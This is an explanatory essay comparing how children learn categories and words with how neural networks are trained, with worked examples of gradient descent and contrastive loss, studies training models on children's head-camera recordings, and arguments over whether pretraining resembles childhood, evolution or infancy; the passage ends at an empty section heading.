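# Comparing how people learn from examples with how neural networks are trained: what the analogy explains and what it does not

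## The two kinds of learning being compared

Category learning is the process by which a person or machine learns from examples to recognize new members of a category. Developmental psychologists study it in children, who learn many categories with little instruction. Engineers train artificial neural networks, which are programs built from many simple arithmetic units, to do it. Since both learn to sort new cases from examples, people often explain networks by comparing them to children, saying that a network shown enough dogs picks up what dogs have in common. Introductory courses on image recognition use the same comparison.

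A two-year-old walks through a park with her father, who points at a terrier and says "dog," and later does the same with a Labrador. The next week she points at a neighbor's poodle and says "dog" herself. An engineer training a neural network to recognize dogs collects several thousand photographs, labels each one "dog" or "not dog," and runs a training program over the collection many times. Given a new photograph of a dog, the trained network outputs a number close to 1, which stands for "dog."

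A category is a set of things that people treat as one kind, such as dogs. An example is one instance that a learner meets, here the terrier or a single photograph. A label is information about which category an example belongs to, such as the father's word or the engineer's tag. Generalization is correct performance on cases outside the examples, and it distinguishes learning a category from memorizing a list. A program that stored every training photograph with its tag would make no mistakes on those photographs but might be useless on new ones.

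For a classifier, a label is the right answer paired with an input, but for an infant it also affects what she stores about the object. LaTourrette, Chan and Waxman (2023), in *A principled link between object naming and representation is available to infants*, showed the same objects to infants of seven and twelve months and varied only the naming. One shared name leads infants to encode what the objects have in common, while a separate name for each object leads them to encode what sets it apart. The child must also work out what a name refers to, since she may see many candidates when she hears it, as *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* points out.

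Most of the time, the child hears no name at all. *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning* (Clerkin and Smith, 2022) analyzed 87 mealtimes recorded by head cameras on 14 infants, who were about nine months old on average. It tracked 40 kinds of object whose names children learn early. On average, each kind came into view in 45% of mealtimes, and someone said its name in 7%. Mealtimes are only one setting, but moments like the father pointing at the terrier are probably rare among the child's encounters with dogs. *Sparse labels, no problems* (LaTourrette and Waxman, 2022) found that by the age of two, children combine the named and unnamed examples.

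A representation is the internal state of a brain or network that stands for an input. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the same examples. Every learner needs one, because a terrier and a Labrador are equally good examples of "dog," "animal," "furry thing" and "thing on a leash," and the learner cannot tell from the examples alone which one the father meant.

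*Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) gives one example of how far the biases of children and neural networks can differ. The study showed the same pairs of invented objects to 24 children aged five to seven and to a neural network. In the easier version of the task, with only one pair in six labeled, the children scored 100% on categories defined by shape, while the network scored 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On categories defined by size, the network scored 91% and the children 69%. Each of the children's scores is based on few observations, but the same tendencies held across the whole experiment.

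### One training step, worked through

Training changes a network's weights, the numbers that determine what output it gives for an input. It is guided by a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Gradient descent changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A single logistic unit is the smallest case that shows all of this, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use one to introduce neural networks to students in *Speech and Language Processing*.

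A logistic unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a sum, z. (The full version also adds a constant, which has the unfortunate name "bias" and has nothing to do with inductive bias. The example here leaves it out.) The unit then passes z through the sigmoid function,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A large positive z gives an output near 1, a large negative z gives an output near 0, and z = 0 gives exactly 0.5.

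Suppose two numbers describe the animal in each photograph, the length of its muzzle and the pointedness of its ears. The first photograph shows a dog, so the correct answer is 1, and the dog's two numbers are (1, 0.5). Both weights start at 0, and the step size, which scales every change to the weights, is 1.

1. The unit computes its output. The sum is 0 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 0, and σ(0) = 0.5. The unit has no leaning either way.
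2. The training program computes the loss. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the unit gave to the correct answer: −ln(0.5), or about 0.69.
3. It then computes how the loss would respond to each weight. For this unit and this loss, the slope for a weight is (output − correct answer) × input. That gives −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 for the first weight and −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 for the second. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss.
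4. It moves each weight against its slope:

   new weight = old weight + step size × (correct answer − output) × input.

The update is therefore (0.5, 0.25). The weights started at 0, so these are also the new weights.
5. On the same photograph, the sum is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, and σ(0.625) is about 0.65. The loss has fallen to about 0.43.

Boyd-Graber's *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* presents the rule in step 4 to students, also with zero weights and a step size of 1. The rule contains nothing about dogs. The muzzle weight moved twice as far as the ear weight only because its input was twice as large.

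Training on one example of a dog has also made the unit more likely to label any photograph a dog. Suppose the next photograph shows a cat with the values (0.2, 1), for which the correct answer is 0. The unit's output is about 0.59, which is too high, so the same rule changes the weights by about (−0.12, −0.59), to (0.38, −0.34). The output for the cat falls to about 0.44, but the output for the dog also falls, from 0.65 to 0.55, because both depend on the same two weights. Training therefore makes repeated passes over many examples to find weights that work tolerably for all of them. Smaller steps help because each example then undoes less of what the others did; a teaching example from Bryn Mawr College uses a step size of 0.1.

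A deep network stacks such units in layers, each layer taking the outputs of the one below as its inputs. In the example, a person chose to measure muzzles and ears, whereas a deep network starts from pixels and has to learn useful features during training. The training examples don't give correct outputs for the units in the middle layers, so an algorithm called backpropagation starts from the loss at the output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights together, usually after averaging over a batch of examples. Training begins from small random weights because units in a layer that all started at zero would receive identical updates and remain copies of one another. Different random starts can produce different trained networks. The network that Qiu and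 Leong trained has 18 layers and turns each picture into a list of 512 numbers, from which a final step much like the logistic unit above produces a yes or no. That list is the network's representation of the picture. It is far harder to interpret than the weights of a single unit, because each number need not correspond to anything people have a name for. By contrast, Jurafsky and Martin describe a unit that classifies film reviews using a weight of 2.5 for the count of positive words and −5.0 for the count of negative ones, which makes the basis for its classifications easy to see.

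The same procedure trains language models, the networks behind chatbots. Jurafsky and Martin note that predicting the next word of a text can be treated as a classification problem, with each word in the vocabulary as a category. The correct answer is the word that comes next in the text, so nobody needs to label the examples.

No one can write out the corresponding five steps for the girl in the park. Something in her brain changed when her father spoke, but neuroscientists would have to work out which connections changed and by what rule.

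### Positive, negative and open analogy

In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a way to divide analogies like this one into three parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates them with her example, which compares a gas to a collection of billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of what gas molecules and billiard balls share, such as having mass. The negative analogy consists of what they do not share, such as the color of the balls. The neutral analogy consists of the respects in which nobody yet knows whether they are alike, such as whether molecules scatter off each other as balls of the same cross section would.

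The open part of an analogy is useful in research because it supplies questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) recounts how Benjamin Franklin in 1749 listed twelve respects in which lightning agreed with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He noted that pointed objects attract the fluid, admitted that nobody knew whether they also attract lightning, and asked for the experiment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with the opposite result: Niels Bohr's model of the atom succeeded with hydrogen, but its open analogies turned out negative for atoms with more than one electron.

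Counting resemblances does not answer an open question, because a resemblance supports a conclusion only if it bears on that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a deliberately silly example. "Has the same color as," said of swans, and "is congruent with," said of line segments, obey the same logical laws, but the fact that swans of one color tend to flock together is no reason to think that congruent lines do. Hesse went further and required a causal connection between the features already shared and the feature inferred. According to the encyclopedia's entry, this is too strict as a general rule, since it would exclude analogies in mathematics. It seems about right for the child and the network, because the conclusions people want to draw about them are causal ones about how learning works.

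Here is a possible first sorting of the everyday comparison. "Open" means only that the comparison, as people usually make it, does not settle the point. Researchers have since taken measurements on several of these points.

| Respect | Child | Image classifier | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes its behavior | Meeting examples | Processing examples | Positive |
| New cases | Names animals she has never met | Classifies photographs from outside the training set | Positive |
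| Source of labels | Words in a busy scene, mostly absent | A tag on every photograph | Negative |
| Influence over its examples | Looks closer, points, asks | None; an engineer chooses them | Negative |
| Learning during use | Continues | Weights normally stay fixed after training | Negative |
| How one example changes the learner | Some change in the brain | Gradient descent | Open |
| Which distinctions come first | | | Open |
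| Which features decide a new case | | | Open |
| Resulting representations | | | Open |
| Steps from input to answer | | | Open |

Physicists already understood billiard balls when they used them to explain gases. Explaining a neural network by comparing it to a child is more awkward, because how children learn is familiar but not well understood. Some researchers therefore reverse the analogy and use networks to think about people. *The New Associationism* (2026) does this, while granting that there is no well-developed theory of the mechanisms of human learning and that current AI systems differ profoundly from human minds. Its question is therefore conditional: if these systems prove to be useful models of how people learn, what follows about people? Any argument from networks to children depends on that condition, and arguments in the other direction need a condition of their own.

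### What people use the comparison to support

People who say that a network learns as a child does may mean any of four claims, and they can easily slide from the modest ones to the ambitious ones without noticing. The claims are logically separate, so evidence that would settle one may have very little bearing on another.

The most modest claim is that a learner can learn from examples without being given explicit rules. Handwritten programs, by contrast, rely on such rules. One from Jurafsky and Martin classifies a review as positive if "love" appears in it without "don't" before it. Such rules break easily, and for many tasks people cannot write good ones. To test the claim, one gives a learner examples and no rules and then tries it on new cases. This test is fairly clean for a network, because the engineer knows everything that went in, but messier for a child, because adults also tell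 children things, such as that dogs bark. The claim is also incomplete without the number of examples needed. Lake and colleagues (2016) observed in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that a child may need only a few examples to grasp what a hairbrush or a pineapple is, while a standard training set for networks held 6,000 examples of each handwritten digit.

A stronger claim is that both learners find trends, meaning that learning from examples consists of extracting statistical regularities. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik (2017), in Scientific American's *An AI That Knows the World Like Children Do*, described networks as extracting the features that all the cat pictures share and the dog pictures lack. A child's correct answers on new cases cannot show that she does the same, because she might instead form a hypothesis about what the word means and check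 it against what she sees. Gopnik thinks this rival account fits the evidence on children better. Telling the accounts apart takes experiments that alter the regularities in the examples, hold the rest constant, and test whether learning changes with them.

Another claim is that a child and a network end up with similar concepts. Two learners can agree on every photograph in a test even if one relies on the animal's outline and the other on the texture of its fur. Their answers would differ only for an object with a dog's outline and the wrong surface. The evidence therefore has to include cases where such features conflict, along with direct comparisons of the representations. *A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) suggests that a model should also match people's accuracy during learning, as well as at the end, when both have received the same examples. It acknowledges that this is difficult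 in practice because it requires knowing which examples a person received while growing up.

The most ambitious claim is that people and neural networks reason alike, meaning that they follow the same steps to turn an input into an answer. A correct answer doesn't show which steps produced it. Two pupils can both write 408 for 17 × 24, one by multiplying and the other from memory. Mistakes reveal more, but they can also mislead. Gopnik wrote that software "reasons differently" from people, and linked this to errors such as taking a random blur for a cat. Such an error is good evidence that the network generalizes differently, but it doesn't show where the difference lies. A system could start from a different representation of the picture, follow the same steps as a person, and still arrive at "cat." To settle this, researchers have to examine the intermediate steps, and preferably alter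 them to see whether the answer changes as the proposed mechanism predicts.

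## What examples each learner receives, and how many

Learning without rules may still take an enormous number of examples. Language models are trained on far more words than a child hears. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* estimates a child's input from recordings in which young children heard an average of 3,600 words an hour. At eight hours a day, that comes to about 10.5 million words a year, or 42 million between the first birthday and the fifth.

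Other recordings give a similar figure. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, counted 697 utterances an hour in video from cameras that children wore, mostly at home, and assumed 4,000 waking hours a year. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, found that utterances in an earlier release of the same recordings averaged five words. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 14 million words a year, including the child's own words.

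Neither figure holds for every child. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, studied Tseltal infants, whom adults rarely address. The infants still knew common nouns, as well as greetings they could only have learned by overhearing. A count of the words addressed to them would be very low, but a count of the words within earshot might not be.

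Chen Yu, a psychologist interviewed in Oppenheimer's *Baby Geniuses* (2026), says that today's language models train on roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand times more language than a child ever hears. If a child hears 42 million words, that would be between 420 billion and 4.2 trillion words. The multiple would be one-fifth as large for a twenty-year-old who had kept hearing words at the same rate.

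The comparison is very different for images. Frank and colleagues used an image network trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet. Four years of waking life contain 58 million images at one per second. At thirty per second, a common rate for head cameras, they contain about 1.7 billion, as many as the network received.

| Unit | Child, over four years | Network | Network's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
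| Words | 42 million | 420 billion to 4.2 trillion | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Images, one per second | 58 million | 1.7 billion | About 30 |
| Images, thirty per second | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion | About 1 |

Eyes do not record separate frames, so neither rate is correct. Thirty consecutive images of a kitchen table are also nearly identical, whereas the internet collection is curated. A child's visual examples therefore seem to lack variety more than quantity. These ratios also cannot show how many examples a particular skill requires, so researchers have tried to find out by training networks on roughly what a child receives.

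### A network trained on one child's recordings

The best-known attempt is *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, which Vong, Wang and colleagues published in Science in 2024. A boy in Australia named Sam wore a head camera on and off from six months old until shortly after his second birthday. The researchers used 61 hours of the video, about 1% of his waking hours according to MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI*. They took 600,000 frames from it and paired them with 37,500 utterances by his parents and other people in the room. In many pairs, the words do not match the frame. In one, Sam is looking at a shape sorter while a parent tells him that he likes the string.

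The model has two encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a list of numbers. One encoder handles frames. The other handles utterances, by averaging the numbers it has learned for each word. Training uses a contrastive objective: it pulls the representations of a frame and its own utterance together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, write it out for a batch of N pairs, where vᵢ is the representation of frame i and uᵢ that of its utterance:

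L(frame) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ) ]

The product vᵢ·uⱼ measures how similar a frame and an utterance are. The constant τ, which Vong and Lake set to 0.07, magnifies small differences in similarity. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the model gives to the correct utterance for a frame, out of all the utterances in the batch. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, as it was for the logistic unit.

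Suppose a batch has three pairs, and the first frame shows a ball. The frame's similarity to its own utterance, "want the ball?", is 0.5, and its similarity to the other two utterances is 0.4 and 0.3. Dividing these by 0.07 and taking exponentials gives about 1,265, 303 and 73. The correct utterance therefore gets a probability of 1,265/1,641, or 0.77, and the loss for this frame is 0.26. Gradient descent then changes the weights to raise the first similarity and lower the other two. A second term matches each utterance to the frames in the same way, and the full loss is the average of the two terms.

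Nobody tells the network which object in a frame is the ball, and any single pair of words and frame may be misleading. But the word "ball" occurs with frames that show balls more often than it would by chance, and over thousands of pairs this regularity outweighs the misleading ones. Psychologists call learning from such regularities cross-situational learning, and have long argued about whether children rely on it.

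To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four frames from Sam's recordings, only one of which belonged to the named category. Over 22 categories it chose correctly 61.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on a vast number of captioned images from the web, scored 66.7% on the same test. The scores are close partly because some of the test's categories are hard for any model. CLIP also did poorly on "floor" and "hand," presumably because they turn up in so many of a toddler's frames. The model had learned names for the things in Sam's house better than it had learned the categories they belong to. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) describes the model's performance on photographs of separate objects on white backgrounds as relatively weak.

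To check whether Sam was an unusually helpful child to learn from, Vong and Lake trained separate networks on automatic transcripts of video from Sam and two other children, about 500 hours in total, and tested each on 41 categories from the same child's recordings. The scores were 51%, 49% and 43%, so the result does not depend on Sam. With about three and a half times as much video of Sam, accuracy on the original 22 categories rose only from 56.9% to 63.2%. After watching some of the recordings behind the lowest score, Vong and Lake suspected that it was low because that child's parents often talked to each other about things the camera could not see.

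### More video and better vision

Frank and colleagues used far more data than the earlier studies, 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. They also separated learning to see from learning which word goes with what, which the earlier studies had mixed together. They fixed the image encoder in advance and trained only the part that links words to images. One set of encoders had learned from the 1.7 billion internet images, and another only from the children's video.

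On a test with photographs of 60 common objects, again with four choices, the best model with an internet-trained encoder scored 81.6%. Models that had learned to see from the children's video did better than chance but scored far lower, whatever the amount of data. All the encoders could sort the test photographs themselves almost perfectly. The difference appeared when a model had to attach words to objects in cluttered rooms. So the 81.6% is not evidence that a child's experience is enough for a network. That model combined a child's words with more varied pictures than any child sees. (A child may have help of her own here, from a visual system that evolution has shaped.)

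Most of the speech was no use for learning names. The utterance referred to something visible in the frame in about 10% of the pairs, though a check against human judgments suggested that the true share was nearer 16%. At 697 utterances an hour, a year would contain roughly 280,000 to 450,000 such utterances. When Frank and colleagues trained their best model on only the matching pairs, its score rose to 88.8%. For learning names, the number of matching pairs is a better measure of input than the number of words.

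Children also improve at a different pace from the models. By her first birthday, a child has been awake for longer than all the video these models trained on, yet she recognizes few of the 40 test words on which Frank and colleagues could compare children with the models. She learns them very quickly during her second year, whereas the models start learning from small amounts of data and improve gradually. The comparison is rough, because a network is trained on the same pairs many times in random order, but it makes it hard to argue that the amount of data alone explains the difference. Frank and colleagues speculate that children speed up because their memory, attention and social understanding are developing at the same time.

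Lin and colleagues have turned the problem into a public competition, the EgoBabyVLM Challenge. Entrants may train only on 863 hours of the children's video and may not use an encoder trained on other data. The main test has about 3,700 trials, on which guessing gives 50%. It covers nouns and adjectives that range from common to rare in the training data, and eight kinds of grammatical construction that a model must match to pictures. As baselines, Lin and colleagues trained CLIP+ with a contrastive objective and LLaVA to produce captions.

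| Model | Training data | Nouns and adjectives | Grammar | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+ | Children's video | 53.4% | 53.8% | 53.6% |
| LLaVA | Children's video | 51.2% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| CLIP+ | Captioned photos, similar amount | 68.8% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| LLaVA | Captioned photos, similar amount | 59.6% | 64.2% | 61.9% |
| CLIP-L, off the shelf | Web-scale | 87.3% | 70.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 4, off the shelf | Web-scale | 92.1% | 75.5% | 83.8% |
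| PE-Core-B, off the shelf | Web-scale | 98.7% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.6, off the shelf | Web-scale | 90.0% | 96.8% | 93.4% |

The models that learned from children's video barely beat guessing on this test, which includes rare words and whole sentences. This is consistent with the 61.6% from Sam's recordings, because that test used 22 of the most common things in one child's life, and the size of the data gap depends on the skill being tested.

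The rows for captioned photos best help explain the failure, since those models received a similar amount of data and did much better. To find out why, Lin and colleagues mismatched some of the captions. CLIP+ scored 65.9% with a quarter of the captions wrong, 64.6% with half wrong, and 61.2% with three quarters wrong. It fell to chance only when every caption was wrong. Training on the children's video, in which perhaps nine utterances in ten do not match the frame, produced a score between those for three quarters wrong and all wrong, roughly as expected if mismatch were the main problem. This evidence is not conclusive, because the test vocabulary varies with the training data.

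### Grammar from child-sized text

The gap looks much smaller when models learn grammar from text alone. The BabyLM challenge, as Vong and Lake describe it, examines what language models can learn from 10 million to 100 million words of text. By the estimate above, a child hears that many words in one to ten years.

Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with less text, training language models on transcripts of the children's video. At the rates above, the transcripts would contain about three million words. The grammar tests check, for example, whether a model prefers a well-formed sentence to an ungrammatical variant, so random guessing would again score 50%. BERT, which learns by filling in missing words, scored 72.9%, while GPT-2, which learns by predicting the next word, scored 61.7%.

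These scores are modest, but the first is far above the 53.8% that CLIP+ scored when it had to match grammar to pictures. Child-sized text evidently contains a lot of information about which sentences are well formed, but much less that a network can use to connect sentences to the world. The amount of text cannot explain the 11-point difference between BERT and GPT-2, because both were trained on the same transcripts. Further training with pictures didn't help either model. BERT fell to 71.8% and GPT-2 to 55.9%.

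### Many views of a few objects

A child's examples are also unevenly distributed, which a count of images doesn't show. In the 1980s the psychologist Carolyn Mervis kept a diary of what her one-year-old son saw and heard, and found that his experience of "duck" came mostly from a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck candy dispenser. She worried that he could not form a general category from so few objects.

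In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) tracked eight categories of object, including cups, spoons, chairs and tables, across the 87 mealtimes that Clerkin and Smith had analyzed. In each category, infants mostly saw the same few objects. On average, a single object accounted for 48% of a category's appearances for a given infant, and the top three for 78%.

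An infant may see the same object upside down, on the floor, half hidden behind a bowl and in different light. When Ramirez and colleagues linked the most similar tenth of the image pairs in each category, they found dense clusters of near-identical views with sparser connections between clusters, a structure they call "lumpy." The infants' images were more richly connected than comparison sets with shuffled category labels.

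To test whether such a distribution could help a learner, the researchers built pairs of small training sets with equal numbers of images. In the lumpy set, a few individuals supplied most of the images, as if a learner had met "dog" mainly through one family pet. The uniform set drew equally on every individual. One version used 1,500 photographs of animal faces, and the other used 3,600 computer-generated views of objects such as chairs and cars. The researchers trained three kinds of network on each set and tested them on individuals not seen in training. Networks trained on the lumpy sets generalized better every time, by about four points on average.

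This is surprising, because machine-learning practice generally favors variety. Ramirez and colleagues propose that many views of one cup teach a learner how appearance changes with angle, light and surroundings, and that this knowledge carries over to other cups. The less familiar cups then connect to the clusters that the familiar one has formed.

Training on a few dominant objects seen in varied views helped the networks only slightly. That such experience helps infants remains a hypothesis, because nobody has yet manipulated their examples in the same way. The networks also received a correct label for every image, which infants do not, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of having a few dominant objects from that of seeing them in varied views. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a few repeated objects must make a poor training set.

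### How children choose their examples

Infants also influence which views they get. They turn their heads, pick things up and bring them close, and once they can talk they ask what things are. An image classifier's training set is fixed before training starts. A network trained on head-camera video doesn't choose its views either, but the video records the choices of the child who wore the camera. Ramirez and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which 80% of children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the center of the image. Jess Sullivan, a psychologist who helped collect Sam's recordings, told MIT Technology Review that she doubted the 2024 study would have worked if babies had not created the data.

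Researchers add eye trackers to record such choices more precisely. *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (2020) tracked where parents and children looked as 34 pairs played freely with 24 toys. Oppenheimer reports that Yu and his colleagues more recently tracked the gaze of parents and toddlers reading picture books together. The child's pointing did more than the parent's to organize attention and reduce uncertainty about a word's meaning, and children learned a word more efficiently when they had directed attention to the picture first.

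Speakers also give children information about what words mean. A toddler who follows her father's gaze to the terrier has far fewer candidates for "dog" than one who hears the word while looking at the pond. Frank and colleagues point to studies in which toddlers who were more sensitive to such cues learned words faster. Those are correlations, and a larger vocabulary may make it easier for a child to follow what adults are talking about. The Tseltal infants' knowledge of greetings shows that a child does not need an adult to arrange the lesson. They could learn from conversations between other people, the kind of speech that seems to have hurt the performance of the weakest of Vong and Lake's networks.

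Alison Gopnik thinks differences like these matter more than the number of words. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) makes her case through three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. The golem is a clay figure that comes to life and escapes control, and Gopnik told the John Templeton Foundation that such stories do not capture what current AI systems are doing. She prefers the folk tale in which travelers offer to make soup from stones and the villagers supply everything that gives it flavor. In an earlier telling, which lmorchard (2025) quotes in *Involuntary Stone Soup AI*, technology executives promise intelligence from a magic algorithm. They say they need only gradient descent, next-word prediction and transformers (the network design behind current language models), but that the result will be even better if people add their texts and images.

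Willison (2025) quotes Alison Gopnik calling language models "cultural technologies," comparable to writing and libraries, which give people access to what others have created. Gopnik is known for the view that a child works more like a scientist, running experiments and revising beliefs, which she discusses in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*. If that is right, the ratio of ten thousand to one compares different sources of knowledge, because the trillions of words are other people's reports of what they found out, while the child is still finding things out for herself.

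One reply is that engineers can build some of the child's advantages into training. *Objects Before Words* (2026) does this for Sam's recordings. The 2024 model matched each utterance to one frame, which might have come a second or two before or after the object appeared. The new version, BabyMind, also tracks objects through a short window of nearby frames and aligns the speech with them. It did better than the 2024 model on Sam's frames and made consistent but modest gains on unfamiliar pictures. Lin and colleagues suggest also adding gaze, pointing and the effects of actions.

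The gain Frank and colleagues got from the matching pairs partly supports the reply, because it came from selecting examples, not adding data. But they selected the pairs with Gemini, a commercial Google model that had already learned what the words meant. A child has to work out which utterances are worth attending to while she is still learning the words, and Frank and colleagues leave building a model that does this to future work.

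## Which stage of a network's history corresponds to childhood

Dividing a network's trillions of words by a child's 42 million assumes, perhaps wrongly, that both totals belong to the same stage of learning. The trillions of words belong to pretraining, the stage in which engineers first train a language model on broad data. Afterwards the model can still learn in context, which means using examples in its prompt without changing its weights. If a user writes that a "blim" is a cup with two handles and then asks for a sentence about a blim, the model can use the word correctly. Whether a network needs more examples than a child depends on which of these two processes corresponds to the child's learning.

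In everyday comparisons, people treat pretraining as the network's childhood. They rarely argue for this, but they rely on it whenever they calculate the ratio of the number of words a network is trained on to the number a child encounters.

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman compares pretraining to evolution and in-context learning to what a person learns in a lifetime. Evolution slowly compressed the experience of countless ancestors into DNA, much as pretraining slowly compresses human writing into weights. A person then learns quickly from new experience, as a model does from the text in its prompt. Buckman also points out that, under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait from one generation to the next follows the slope of fitness upward, as gradient descent follows the slope of the loss downward.

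Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, place pretraining in the first months of life. A foundation model is a network that engineers pretrain on broad data and later adapt to many tasks. Human babies can do very little, whereas horses and chickens can walk on the day they are born (Trinity College Dublin, *Babies use 'helpless' infant period to learn powerful foundation models*, 2024). Cusack and colleagues argue that comparisons of brain development across species contradict the usual explanation, which is that human babies are born early, with immature brains. They propose that infants spend the helpless period in self-supervised learning, in which the data supply the target, and that this makes later abilities easier to acquire.

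### How much a genome can hold

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gives the fullest argument for including evolution in the comparison. He starts with animals that have had almost no time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by mothers of another deer mouse species still grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behavior comes from the genome and not from a clever learning algorithm.

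The genome is small, however. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can take four forms and so carries 2 bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes.

Zador rounds this up to a gigabyte, about an hour of streaming video. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need

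10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes.

That is roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even if the whole genome described the brain. Zador puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. By the same method, a list of its connections would fit into 8 kilobytes, and the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

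This arithmetic rules out a human genome that lists an adult's connections one by one, but a great deal of ability could still be innate, because a rule can be far shorter than a list of the connections it produces. In Zador's example, a single rule connects each neuron in a grid to its four nearest neighbors, however many neurons there are. The arithmetic also doesn't show how much is innate. Evidence for that has to come from behavior, and most of Zador's examples are of other animals. For primates, he proposes that innate circuits supply a scaffold and learning fills it in. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, but experience determines which faces they come to know. Zador suggests that language may work similarly in children, though he offers no comparable experiment.

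The size of the genome is also a problem for Buckman's mapping. Pretraining passes on every weight, and a model with a billion weights, stored at two bytes each, already takes up more space than the genome. Buckman raises this point and adds that a model at the start of a session is far more capable than a newborn. A reader commented on his essay that the useful part of a network is probably much smaller than the number of weights suggests. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* gives this some support. Its method compresses a network's weights into a much smaller "genome," and the network rebuilt from that genome performs well without further training.

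Even with compression, pretraining would not fully correspond to evolution, because it also supplies things that evolution could not. For example, a language model learns from its training text that Lima is the capital of Peru, which a person can only learn after birth. Zador therefore draws a more cautious conclusion than Buckman. In animals, individual learning is nested inside evolution, and training a network has to do the work of both. He thinks "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate, or as inaccurate, a name for supervised learning as the existing one.

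### Comparing the three mappings

| Feature | Pretraining as childhood | Pretraining as evolution, in-context learning as a person's learning | Pretraining as early infancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | Poor match for words, closer for images | Good match | Poor match |
| Whether learning lasts | Good match | Poor match for in-context learning | Good match |
| What the learner forgets | Poor match | Loose match | Unclear |
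| Whether the learner acts | Poor match | Fair match | Disputed |

Buckman's mapping fits best when comparing the number of examples. Zador counts quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and any training set is small by comparison. A handful of examples can be enough for both a person and a prompted model.

The analogy between a session and childhood is weakest on how long learning lasts. Buckman treats the start of a session as a model's birth, so each session is a separate life. A model given the definition of "blim" in one session can't use it in a new session the next day unless someone supplies it again, whereas a child who learns "terrier" may know the word for eighty years. Weight changes do last, which is a reason to treat pretraining as childhood or infancy.

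Buckman notes that further training on one skill can ruin a network's performance on another, whereas a person's skills fade but don't suddenly vanish. He thinks evolution is more like the network, and a commenter gives the example of our ancestors losing the ability to breathe underwater. The likeness is loose, since a lineage loses an ability over many generations, often because the ability has stopped being useful. Whether a network's pretraining survives depends heavily on what engineers do to the network afterwards, so pretraining may or may not resemble infancy in this respect.

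The main dispute over comparing infancy to pretraining is whether the learner acts. A network in pretraining does not choose its data or do anything with what it has learned. Cusack and colleagues describe the infant's early representations as "not yet connected to outputs." Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu reply in *'Helpless' infants are active, goal-directed agents* (2025) that infants act from birth and learn from the results. Within weeks, babies cry in targeted ways that bring adults to them. Between two and five months, they begin making sounds specifically to get a response. By three months, their own experience of acting changes what they expect other people to do.

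Zettersten and colleagues also derive a prediction from the infancy mapping. If a long period without action helps learning, babies who start moving early should be at a disadvantage later. But babies who walk earlier tend to talk earlier. This is only a correlation, and some children may develop faster in every respect. Walking also begins well after the first few months. Still, the evidence that infants act early is hard to dismiss, and Cusack and colleagues would do better to keep the claim that early sensory learning speeds up later learning and drop the claim that infants don't act on it. The mapping would then be less exact. Cusack told Medical Xpress (2024) that foundation models need vastly more data than babies, and that researchers have yet to compare learning in brains and AI directly.

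A model answering a prompt comes closer to acting, since it can output a question and then use the reply. This supports Buckman's view, although many in-context experiments give the model only a fixed list of examples.

### Slow training that produces a fast learner

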